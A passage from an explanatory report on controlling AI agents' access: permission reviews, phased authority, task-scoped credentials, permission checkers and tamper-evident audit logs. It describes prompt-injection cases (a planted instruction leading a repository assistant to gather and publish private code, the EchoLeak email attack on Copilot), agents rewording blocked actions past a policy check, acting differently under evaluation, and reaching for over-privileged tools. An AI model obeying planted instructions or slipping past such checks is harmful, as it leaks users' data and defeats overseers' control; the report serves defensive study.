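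Giving the reviewer fewer decisions could improve the review. Grouping the assistant's permissions as in the first table reduces 2,000 entries to four questions, which the owner can answer from knowledge of the job. Usage data also helps if the reviewer remembers its limits. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests assigning "data owners" who are responsible for access to particular data. It also gives the example of a direct manager who reviews a team's access monthly and a senior manager who reviews it again each quarter. The second review adds protection only if the senior manager checks the access instead of just trusting the first review.

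It may be more effective to let each permission lapse unless somebody writes down a reason to keep it. An inattentive reviewer then removes access instead of preserving it, and the mistake is easier to notice because people complain when an agent stops working, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed about mistakes that refuse access. However, some agents will fail at bad moments, and staff who tire of this may start pasting in the same reason every time.

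AWS and the Council offer their suggestions as good practice and report no trials of them. An organisation could test its own reviewers by adapting the method of Anthropic's experiment. It could add clearly unnecessary permissions to the list, have them apply only to empty test repositories so that they do no harm, and count how many the reviewers remove. If they remove 10 of 20, *p* in the formula above is roughly 50%. Removing all 20 would still leave some doubt, since a reviewer who catches 86% of such permissions has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. Planted permissions are also likely to be easier to spot than real ones, which usually had some justification once.

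### Testing an agent before giving it more authority

The reviewer first checks whether an agent needs a permission. When the owner wants to give the agent more authority, or to keep a powerful permission after a change of model, the reviewer also has to check whether the agent can use that access safely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access in phases. The organisation using the agent keeps evaluating it, and uses the results to decide when to extend its access and when to withdraw it after failures.

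Utah provides a clear example. In October 2026, the state began a pilot that allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin. According to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

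The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the authority in scope and time. It waives certain rules for the company for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. Any amendment to the proposal needs written approval signed by all parties.

Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), an April letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes the phases. Physicians first approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally check random samples. The company has to demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before the next begins. When the AI and a physician disagree,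 reviewers assess the risk with an established scoring method. Eleven of the board's 14 members had called on the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused, mainly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but said they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, Doctronic's first phase covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, and physicians later sample about 10%. Counting each class separately seems wise, since success with one type of drug may be a poor guide to success with another. Similarly, a long record of good summaries from the repository assistant is weak evidence that it will write good code.

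### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians in the acne pilot found no errors at all. If the true error rate is *r*, the probability of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, which is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Doctronic's 250 renewals would give a bound of about 1.2% for each class of drug.

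These are upper limits, and the real rate could be far lower. But an error rate of 0.6% would mean 6 errors in every 1,000 prescriptions. That may be tolerable if the errors cause mild skin irritation, and much less so if they involve a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. To show with the same confidence that serious errors affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, physicians would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

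The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- *The reviewers notice every error.* If they notice only half, the bound after 500 patients doubles to about 1.2%. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view may be inclined to agree with it, and some harms appear only weeks later.
- *Later patients resemble the early ones.* The first 500 people to try such a service may be younger or healthier than those who follow.
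- *Errors are independent.* If the AI mishandles one uncommon condition every time, the record will look perfect until a patient with that condition arrives.
- *The system stays the same.* If the company replaced the model after patient 300, only the last 200 cases would come from the new one, and they would support a bound of about 1.5%.

The last assumption is the most troublesome for agents because companies replace models so often. Anthropic's simulations, described earlier, showed how much successive models can differ. The old record is still partly useful after the model changes. For instance, a rule restricting the AI to a short list of treatments would still apply and would still prevent some errors. But the 0.6% bound describes the old model's decisions, and it is hard to say how much confidence it should give us in the new model.

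Sampling may be slow to reveal a change for the worse. If physicians checked 20 cases a week and a new model made errors in 2% of cases, they would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in any given week. They would need about eight weeks for a 95% chance of seeing one. With a 10% sample like Doctronic's, about nine errors go unexamined for every one a physician checks.

A better approach is to test the new model before it takes over. The company could run it on saved cases and have physicians review the decisions that differ from the old model's. This exposes no patients to risk and lets the physicians focus on what has changed, though it will miss errors that both models make. It works better for single decisions than for long tasks, because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, once a coding agent takes a different first step, the saved tool outputs no longer match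 what it would have seen.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under different models, tools and levels of access. They also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, and that small changes in wording can affect the results of existing tests. Good results on saved cases therefore probably shouldn't be enough to restore full authority. The new model could return to an earlier stage, where people approve its actions before they take effect. If it did well on the saved cases, this stage could cover fewer cases than it did the first time.

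For the repository assistant, this would mean having a new model propose code changes for the owner to accept or reject before it can change the code directly. Mistakes in code are often easy to undo, so the owner might reasonably review 50 proposals instead of 500. If the owner found no errors in those 50, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 6%.

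## Granting permissions for one task at a time

An organisation can work out the few permissions an agent needs for each task and grant them for a short time, instead of searching later for permissions it no longer needs. These task-scoped permissions expire on their own, whereas standing permissions, such as those in the repository assistant's classic GitHub token, last until somebody removes them.

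Some companies already give staff temporary access to sensitive systems on request, usually after a person or a fixed workflow approves it. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies otherwise settled for role-based permissions because resetting an employee's access for every task took too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions in about a second.

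### From the task to a set of permissions

In Noyan's design, an agent receives a permission only if three separate filters allow it:

- A role ceiling sets the most that agents in a given department may hold.
- A classifier, which is a model separate from the agent, reads the task and estimates how likely it is to need each permission.
- A list of prohibitions blocks dangerous combinations, such as reading a company database and sending requests to the internet.

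The classifier has to be more confident before it grants a riskier permission. The recommended threshold is 0.8 for the riskiest group and 0.4 for the least risky. The agent doesn't help choose its permissions, because a hijacked agent could invent reasons for needing all of them.

If the user asks the repository assistant to summarise one project's open issues, the assistant should get permission only to list and read issues in that repository. A request to fix a failing build should add permission to change the project's code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that an agent fixing a failing test should not also get write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software. But builds sometimes fail because of a mistake in the pipeline's settings, and no one could tell that from the user's request.

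A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be enough for a task without either containing the other. An agent that has to notify a colleague, for instance, could send an email or post in a chat channel. Somebody has to decide which the organisation prefers.

### Issuing the credential and checking each call

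Next, a service that the agent does not control issues a credential for the chosen permissions. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub already supports much of this. A GitHub App, which is software registered with GitHub under its own identity, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The user also has to delete the classic token.

Even a narrow credential may allow too much. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives an example. Under OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, a user can authorise an agent to make transfers, but not specifically to "transfer $100 to Bob". A check at each call can enforce the narrower rule by comparing the tool and its inputs with the task. It would let the repository assistant read an issue in the project's repository, but refuse the call if the assistant named a private repository instead.

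Surapani and colleagues recommend running this check in several places. They note that a check close to the model can use information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the service, which often receives only the credential. Instructions in the model's prompt are a poor substitute because text that the model reads later can override those instructions, as Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

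*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that fixes an agent's permissions before the agent reads anything in the repository, so an instruction planted there cannot widen them. The system also gives each sub-agent narrower permissions.

The permissions then have to end when the agent has finished using them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over a whole run, since an agent can pass every check and still hold permissions it no longer needs. The system in *Lingering Authority* (2026) withdraws a permission when the part of the task that needs it ends, and rejects any later attempt to use it. The repository assistant could lose write access as soon as it submitted its fix, even if it still had to write a report.

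### Excess permissions and false denials

Noyan tested the three filters on office tasks for a fictional company with six departments. He trained a small classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on another 100. The 15 possible permissions were each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. The table compares each arrangement with an agent that holds all 15.

| Arrangement | Risk-weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
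|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role ceiling is a fairer starting point. The classifier removed 78.3% of what the ceiling left. With both in place, the average task kept about 4.9 of the 31 points, and about half a point of that was excess.

The false denials are a serious problem. Before the experiment, Noyan committed to two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and average precision (the share of grants that were correct) had to be at least 90%. No setting met both. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier at similar settings. Because the test had only 100 tasks,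 the small classifier's true rate of false denials could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

More capable models may not solve this problem. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to write file permissions for 120 command-line tasks. The models often left out access that a task required and granted access it never used. With more reasoning, each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently.

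Noyan's figures do not show how much misuse the system would prevent, because every task in the test was legitimate. He acknowledges that someone who manipulated the task description could obtain any permissions up to the role ceiling, except the prohibited combinations. The prohibitions added nothing when the classifier was working. Without it, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two conflicting permissions. Noyan suggests enforcing the prohibition only when an agent tries to use both, but he has not yet tested this.

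The computing delay is probably tolerable. Noyan cites response times of 0.6 to 1 second for Claude Haiku, and shorter times for small classifiers, though he did not measure them himself. A delay that short hardly matters if it occurs once per task, but if a similar model checked each of 200 calls in a long run, the checks would add two or three minutes.

Waiting for people is likely to be worse. At a 23% rate of false denials, an agent that handled 50 tasks a day would need help with 11 or 12 of them. That could bring back the habitual approvals described earlier. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) proposes offering users limited choices, such as read-only access to one folder, instead of blanket rules such as "Always Allow".

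An organisation can measure this burden in advance. In Noyan's observe-only mode, the agent keeps every permission under its role ceiling, and the system records each call that would have been refused under enforcement. This mode adds no protection, but the agent's owner can use the records to find out which refusals would have been mistakes.

### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

Even within a well-chosen set of permissions, an agent may have several ways to do a job. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran eight models on the 544 scenarios from the earlier test of tool choice. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the personnel system or by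 writing directly to its database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error and the next succeeds, so an agent never needs a more powerful one.

The researchers tried adding a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10", and an instruction to follow least privilege and retry at the same level after an error. As a control, they also tried labels giving irrelevant response times. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions rose most:

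| What the agent was given | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved premature use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The agent would try each standard tool once, get three errors, and then use a powerful tool. Three other models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped after the errors and reported them, so it rarely used a powerful tool but completed only about 20% of tasks. Some owners would prefer that an agent stop and report the errors, although this counted as a failure in the experiment.

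These results may overstate how much labels help, because the costs perfectly separated standard tools from powerful ones in every scenario. Even so, in the best condition Qwen used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios. Labels and instructions take little effort to add and seem worth including, but withholding the database tool from a task that doesn't need it would be much more reliable.

### Elastic least privilege

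An agent may find halfway through a task that it needs more access. The "elastic least privilege" proposal from Parkinson and colleagues lets it request more within fixed limits. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most it can obtain without a policy change, and the organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which rules out certain combinations of permissions. Access above the baseline is granted as a lease, which in their example lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

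Leases draw on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

1/(1 − φ) × Σ(h × w),

where the sum covers every lease the agent holds. The power of a permission, w, is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination already present in the session. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of these present, costs rise by half, and with two they triple. The service that issues permissions refuses any request that would add the third. It also remembers what the agent held earlier in the session, since the agent may still have the data it read.

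Parkinson and colleagues simulate the repository assistant with a budget of 600 units. Asked to fix a build, it reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for another six minutes at about 14 units a minute, for a total of 93. If it had taken both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240.

In another run, the assistant encounters a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gains read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. Its owner then receives a single request for access to 22 repositories, which should look suspicious when the task is only to summarise issues. The ceiling prevents the assistant from publishing anything.

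In this example, the budget only limited the damage, whereas a narrow token would have prevented it. The proposal therefore gives up some protection in exchange for fewer interruptions. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and present no experimental results for it. The experiment with tool labels tests one part of the proposal, whether agents respond to visible costs, but it had no enforced budget.

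### Whether checks at each action can replace periodic review

The strongest argument for task-scoped permissions is that agents act quickly. An agent that calls a tool once a minute makes about 260,000 calls between six-monthly reviews, and any of them could misuse a permission that the next review would have removed. Task scoping withholds that permission before the first call. Noyan adds that this protection does not rely on anyone recognising bad behaviour, because an agent cannot use a credential that nobody has issued, however capable or deceptive it is.

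Defenders of periodic review can reply that the rules for each task still come from a policy, which people have to write and correct. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which authorises individual calls, relies on a separate policy for each domain, written from descriptions of that domain's tools and tasks. In Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the first full set of tasks generated for the fictional company included 46 cases in which a task needed a permission that its department's ceiling did not allow. Revising the policy reduced these to 3. Real policies probably have similar gaps, and an automated system will repeat a mistake on every relevant task until somebody fixes the policy.

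Task descriptions also leave a lot unstated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on software operations tasks. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the intended scope. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose, and the checker let it delete files belonging to someone else. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any tool.

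When the researchers added the missing rules and repeated the checks, approvals of out-of-scope actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Some checks also required earlier tool outputs. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker needs those outputs to learn who owns the job. In a comparison across several models with the rules already stated, adding the outputs cut wrongly approved cancellations from 60% to 4%.

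The benchmark deliberately uses vague requests, so the original failure rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The researchers also took their rules from the answer key and did not test how hard such rules are to write or keep up to date. But the result is good evidence that a checker cannot enforce a limit it has not been given. Stronger models did not reliably help.

Manipulated text is harder to deal with. For example, if a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file, *Beyond OAuth* (2026) predicts that its system will block the task unless the agent first replaces the reference to the file with the instructions themselves. Whoever wrote the file could then influence which permissions the agent receives. Finalizing permissions before the agent reads any untrusted text avoids this, but causes a false denial whenever the agent learns something that legitimately changes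 what it needs. Letting the agent request more permissions reduces those denials but gives an attacker another opportunity. None of these studies has found a way around this trade-off.

The argument about speed is convincing for individual permissions but much weaker for the policy, which changes slowly and depends on what the organisation wants. Periodic review therefore still seems necessary, though for fewer and different decisions.

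### What periodic review still has to cover

With expiring permissions, the reviewer only has to decide whether the repository assistant may obtain write access when the build breaks, not whether it should keep that access all year for a build that breaks once.

Reviewers can check the policy by sampling tasks and comparing the permissions issued or refused with those the tasks needed. Some refusals will show that the policy forbids something a task needs, which *Permission Denied* (2026) calls "blocked by design". The policy's owner then has to change the rule or accept that the agent won't do that task. Reviewers should check the policy again when there is a new classifier. Noyan warns that if the classifier is an outside company's model, an update could change how freely it grants permissions without the organisation knowing.

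The role ceiling or envelope needs to be reviewed as carefully as standing permissions, because it limits the damage when the classifier makes a mistake or someone deceives it. If the repository assistant's ceiling covers all 50 of its user's repositories, a manipulated task could give it access to any of them. The assistant's owner could reduce the ceiling to the one repository the assistant works on.

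Exceptions also need attention because they are in effect standing permissions. They include "Always Allow" rules, emergency accounts and credentials that tool servers retain. Under the elastic proposal, the owner also has to decide whether to add frequently leased permissions to the baseline. Parkinson and colleagues caution that frequent use shows that a permission is needed, but not that it is safe to hold permanently.

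Someone also has to check whether the agent is still needed. If the repository assistant runs on a weekly schedule, it will receive a new token with appropriate permissions each week, even after its owner has left and nobody reads the summaries. Each token expires within an hour, but the schedule continues until a person cancels it.

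## What an audit trail records and how it is protected from alteration

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of an agent's actions, their authorisation and their results, kept so that other people can check them. An agent with task-scoped permissions may hold a different token every hour, so its current settings reveal little about what it could do earlier, and investigators can find out only if its permissions were recorded at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the trail should also cover decisions people make about the system, such as who approved a new model version or waived a rule. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, build logs and email threads in many organisations.

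### What one entry has to contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct an action from its entry. Suppose the repository assistant's owner asks it to fix a failing build, and it changes one file. The table gives a hypothetical entry for that change. Several fields contain a hash, a fixed-length string computed from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, so comparing hashes shows whether the data has changed.

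| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Position | Session 7f3a, entry 6 |
| Time | 18 November 2026, 09:42:07 UTC |
| Written by | Tool gateway |
| Acting for | User mkeller |
| Agent | repo-assistant, version 3.2 |
| Model | example-model, version of 2 October 2026 |
| Instructions | Request: "Fix the failing build"; standing instructions, version 14 |
| Data retrieved | Build log 8841 (hash 5d20…); build.py (hash 77ae…) |
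| Tool | Update a file; GitHub MCP server 1.11.0 |
| Arguments | Repository acme/parser; branch fix-build; file build.py; new content (hash c41f…) |
| Permission relied on | Change code in acme/parser; token hash b93e…; expires 10:30; policy version 12 |
| Human approval | mkeller approved content c41f… at 09:41:58 |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed; see entry 5 |
| Result | Success; GitHub change 3be8… |
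| Sub-agents | log-reader summarised build log 8841; see entries 2 and 3 |
| Previous entry's hash | 9c1e… |
| This entry's hash | e07b… |

The gateway is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It sees each tool call and can refuse it.

An audit record can easily leave out an action's arguments, but reviewers need them to tell what the action did. "Update a file" could describe a harmless repair or an attack on the script that releases the software. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds this gap in a draft on agent authorisation from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

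The approval field contains a hash of the exact content the owner approved. Without the hash, a reviewer could not rule out that the agent showed the owner one change and submitted another.

Entry 6 also refers back to entry 5, which the gateway wrote before it let the call through. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, requires such an early entry whenever a policy check refuses an agent's decision or refers it to a person. An entry written afterwards cannot show that the check came first. Early entries also help after a crash, because if entry 5 exists and entry 6 does not, investigators know that the change may have gone ahead.

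Developers disagree about whether to include the model's stated reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) groups its fields under eight headings, which distinguish the action a model proposed from the command that ran. It excludes reasoning because the form varies between models and because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Investigators may still need the reasoning, as the discussion below of the link between causes and records shows. A reasonable compromise is to keep the reasoning in the transcript and only its hash in the audit trail, though this doesn't settle how far investigators should believe it.

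### Five dimensions of an auditable record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The last column shows how they apply to the repository assistant.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the assistant's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a file update but not which file |
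| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that the gateway refused |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | It omits who approved the change |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the sub-agent that made the call but not the user who started the work |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

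Nian and colleagues measure the first dimension by coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of necessary fields that each logged action retains. If the assistant took 20 relevant actions and the log has 19 of them, each with half its necessary fields, coverage is 95% and fidelity is 50%. An organisation that only counts entries would think this log was nearly complete.

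Lifecycle coverage matters because the same action can look innocent or suspicious depending on what came before it. In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the email, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the second attempt cannot tell whether the agent was getting around the policy. Missing phases are also ambiguous, since an approval may be absent from the log because nobody gave it or because nobody recorded it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and colleagues consider the problem open.

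Checking an action against a rule can show that it complied or that it broke the rule, or the log may not have enough information to tell. If the log format has no field for the approver, nobody can use the log to check a rule that the owner must approve code changes, no matter how many entries it holds. This analysis covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes, for example, a rule against revealing information that might identify a customer.

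The five dimensions make a good checklist, but the evidence for the framework as a whole is thin. Nian and colleagues tested separate parts of it with tools they built themselves, and did not fully audit a working system. They also don't say how high coverage or fidelity has to be.

### Which records reveal which causes

A record may show exactly what an agent did and still leave the cause unclear. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other industries that investigate accidents. They divide causes into three types:

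- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the host software around the model.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular situation, including the task, the tools and the information the agent read.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out a choice. The term does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

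These types usually combine. Suppose again that private text turns up in a public repository. Investigators could consider at least four explanations, and would need different records to check each one.

| Possible cause | Type | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The host's filter missed a planted instruction | System | The filter's inputs and outputs; a list of recent changes to the host |
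| A stranger planted an instruction in an issue | Contextual | The issue's text as the assistant read it |
| The token also covered private repositories | Contextual | The tools and access the assistant had that day |
| The model confused one repository with another | Cognitive | Its stated reasoning, tool calls and final answer |

The second row shows why the host needs to keep a copy of what the assistant received, not just a link to the issue. Whoever planted the instruction can edit or delete the issue afterwards.

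Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for its user's request or recognised that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway. The two failures might need different fixes. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, its intermediate prompts and its reasoning. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix to judge whether the fix was adequate.

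Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep what investigators need to rerun the incident, such as the exact model version, its settings and the host's code. These are easy to overlook because they are not events, so a log would not normally include them.

### Gaps and volume

Nian and colleagues report that current records often omit errors, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Investigators are likely to ask about these steps, since a run in which everything worked rarely needs explaining. Reads are also commonly missing, and GitHub's log stream can omit them entirely.

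Storage space is seldom a good reason for such gaps. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format uses 512 bytes per entry, so six months of entries for an agent that calls a tool once a minute would take up roughly 130 megabytes.

Transcripts are much larger, partly because the model receives the whole run so far at every step. If each of 200 steps adds about the same amount of text, a host that saves the model's full input each time stores 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 portions, although only 200 are new. Saving each portion once and referring to it by its hash reduces this about a hundredfold without losing any information.

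Finding the right entry may be harder than storing it. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check behind a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on a dedicated field returned only the right entry. They wrote both the incident and the queries, and a mature commercial log system would probably do better than their text search. Still, giving each fact its own field takes little work, and an organisation cannot easily do it after an incident.

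### Privacy and retention

An audit trail detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's work also contains a lot of information about the people it worked for. Sharif's format allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the trail, not the raw originals. An organisation that needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system with its own access controls.

Hashes have two drawbacks. An investigator who has only the hash of an instruction cannot read the instruction, and can only check whether a given text matches it. A hash may also hide very little when there are few possible values. Anyone who knows the names of the user's 50 repositories can hash all 50 and see which one the assistant used.

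Encryption is more flexible. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's content with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. To erase the content, the operator must destroy both the entry keys and the batch key from which the software derives them, because otherwise the software could derive them again.

Erasing an entry can conflict with protecting the log against tampering, because each entry's hash depends on its content. Under Sharif's format, a marker replaces the deleted entry and keeps its original hash, and the checking software accepts the mismatch. A dishonest operator could use such markers to make the removal of embarrassing entries look legitimate, so somebody independent should probably approve them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a neater method. Its hashes cover a fingerprint of the content instead of the content, so the operator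 can erase the content and the log still passes its checks. The log records the erasure as a new entry.

An audit trail can expose people even if it records no content. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) warns that the identifier linking an agent's actions across several services also lets those services track the agent's user. It suggests replacing the identifier with a meaningless code when records pass between organisations.

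Retention periods are partly a legal matter, but they also determine which incidents an organisation can investigate. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its policies. Under some customers' contracts, it stored nothing by default. A customer who relied on the provider's copy and discovered a leak 90 days after it happened would probably find no transcript. Sharif recommends keeping audit entries for at least 6 months, or 12 for systems that European law classes as high-risk.

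Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for an initial period, which would be longer for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions, and extending it when an investigation begins. This seems sensible, but it works poorly for harms that emerge slowly, because the records are gone before anyone knows to extend the period.

### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

An ordinary log is a file or database table that an administrator can edit. To make edits detectable, the gateway can hash each new entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that every hash depends on all the entries before it.

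A toy version shows how this works. Let each entry's content be a number, and let its hash be the last two digits of

7 × (previous hash) + content,

starting from a previous hash of 0. The last column shows the hashes after someone changes entry 3 from 30 to 31.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 30, changed to 31 | 33 | 34 |
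| 4 | 8 | 39 | 46 |
| 5 | 61 | 34 | 83 |

Entry 4 still contains 33 as its previous hash, but entry 3 now produces 34. If the person corrects entry 4, its hash changes and no longer matches what entry 5 contains. Each correction moves the mismatch to the next entry, so the person has to rewrite every later entry to remove it.

With a two-digit hash, someone could easily find a different change that left the hash the same. Real systems commonly use SHA-256, whose hashes have 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The software also has to write every entry in one fixed format, because even an extra space would change the hash.

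The chain doesn't protect against somebody who controls the whole log. They can change entry 3 and recompute all the later hashes, and the resulting chain will be valid. Recomputing the hashes for a thousand entries takes a computer a fraction of a second.

Digital signatures make it harder to rewrite a log undetected, because an intruder without the signing key cannot produce valid signatures for the new entries. Nian and colleagues rank integrity on four levels, from lowest to highest: no protection, append-only storage, hash chains and signed entries. Even at the highest level, whoever holds the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. If the agent holds the key, anyone who hijacks the agent can do the same. Sharif therefore recommends that, for better-verified agents, a separate component write the entries and sign them with its own key.

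### Checking one entry among a million

Checking a single entry in a chain is slow because the auditor needs everything between that entry and a hash they trust. A tree of hashes avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains at the top.

In a log of eight entries, an auditor who trusts the top hash can check entry 3 using three other hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines entry 3's hash with each of these in turn and checks whether the final result equals the top hash. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the check, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A million entries need about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

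The auditor also never sees the other 999,999 entries, which helps with privacy. An organisation can show a customer the entry about their own account and prove that it is in the log without revealing anyone else's.

The method has worked at a large scale. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. It also points to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses such trees to record billions of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

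### Copies of the latest hash

Hash trees and hash chains both depend on a hash that the auditor trusts. If an operator deletes the last 50 entries of a 1,000-entry log, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain. An outsider who kept the hash of entry 1,000 could detect the deletion because the log would no longer produce that hash. They could detect a complete rewrite of the log in the same way.

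Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The table shows the share of attempts that each arrangement detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
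| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. These results follow from how the methods work, so more trials are unlikely to change them, even though ten positions is a small sample.

The hash stored outside the system protects only the entries that existed when it was copied. If the assistant produces one entry a second and the gateway sends out a hash after every 100 entries, an intruder could alter or drop up to 100 seconds of recent history undetected. Entries written after the intruder takes control may be false from the start. A hash cannot restore a lost log, so the organisation also needs backups.

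Bindschaedler and colleagues think a chain with storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Two companies that expect to disagree could name a trusted third party in advance. For companies that have not done so, the researchers' system publishes hashes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They project that publishing one hash per 100 entries would cost $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most organisations checking their own agents probably don't need a public blockchain.

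### What protection costs

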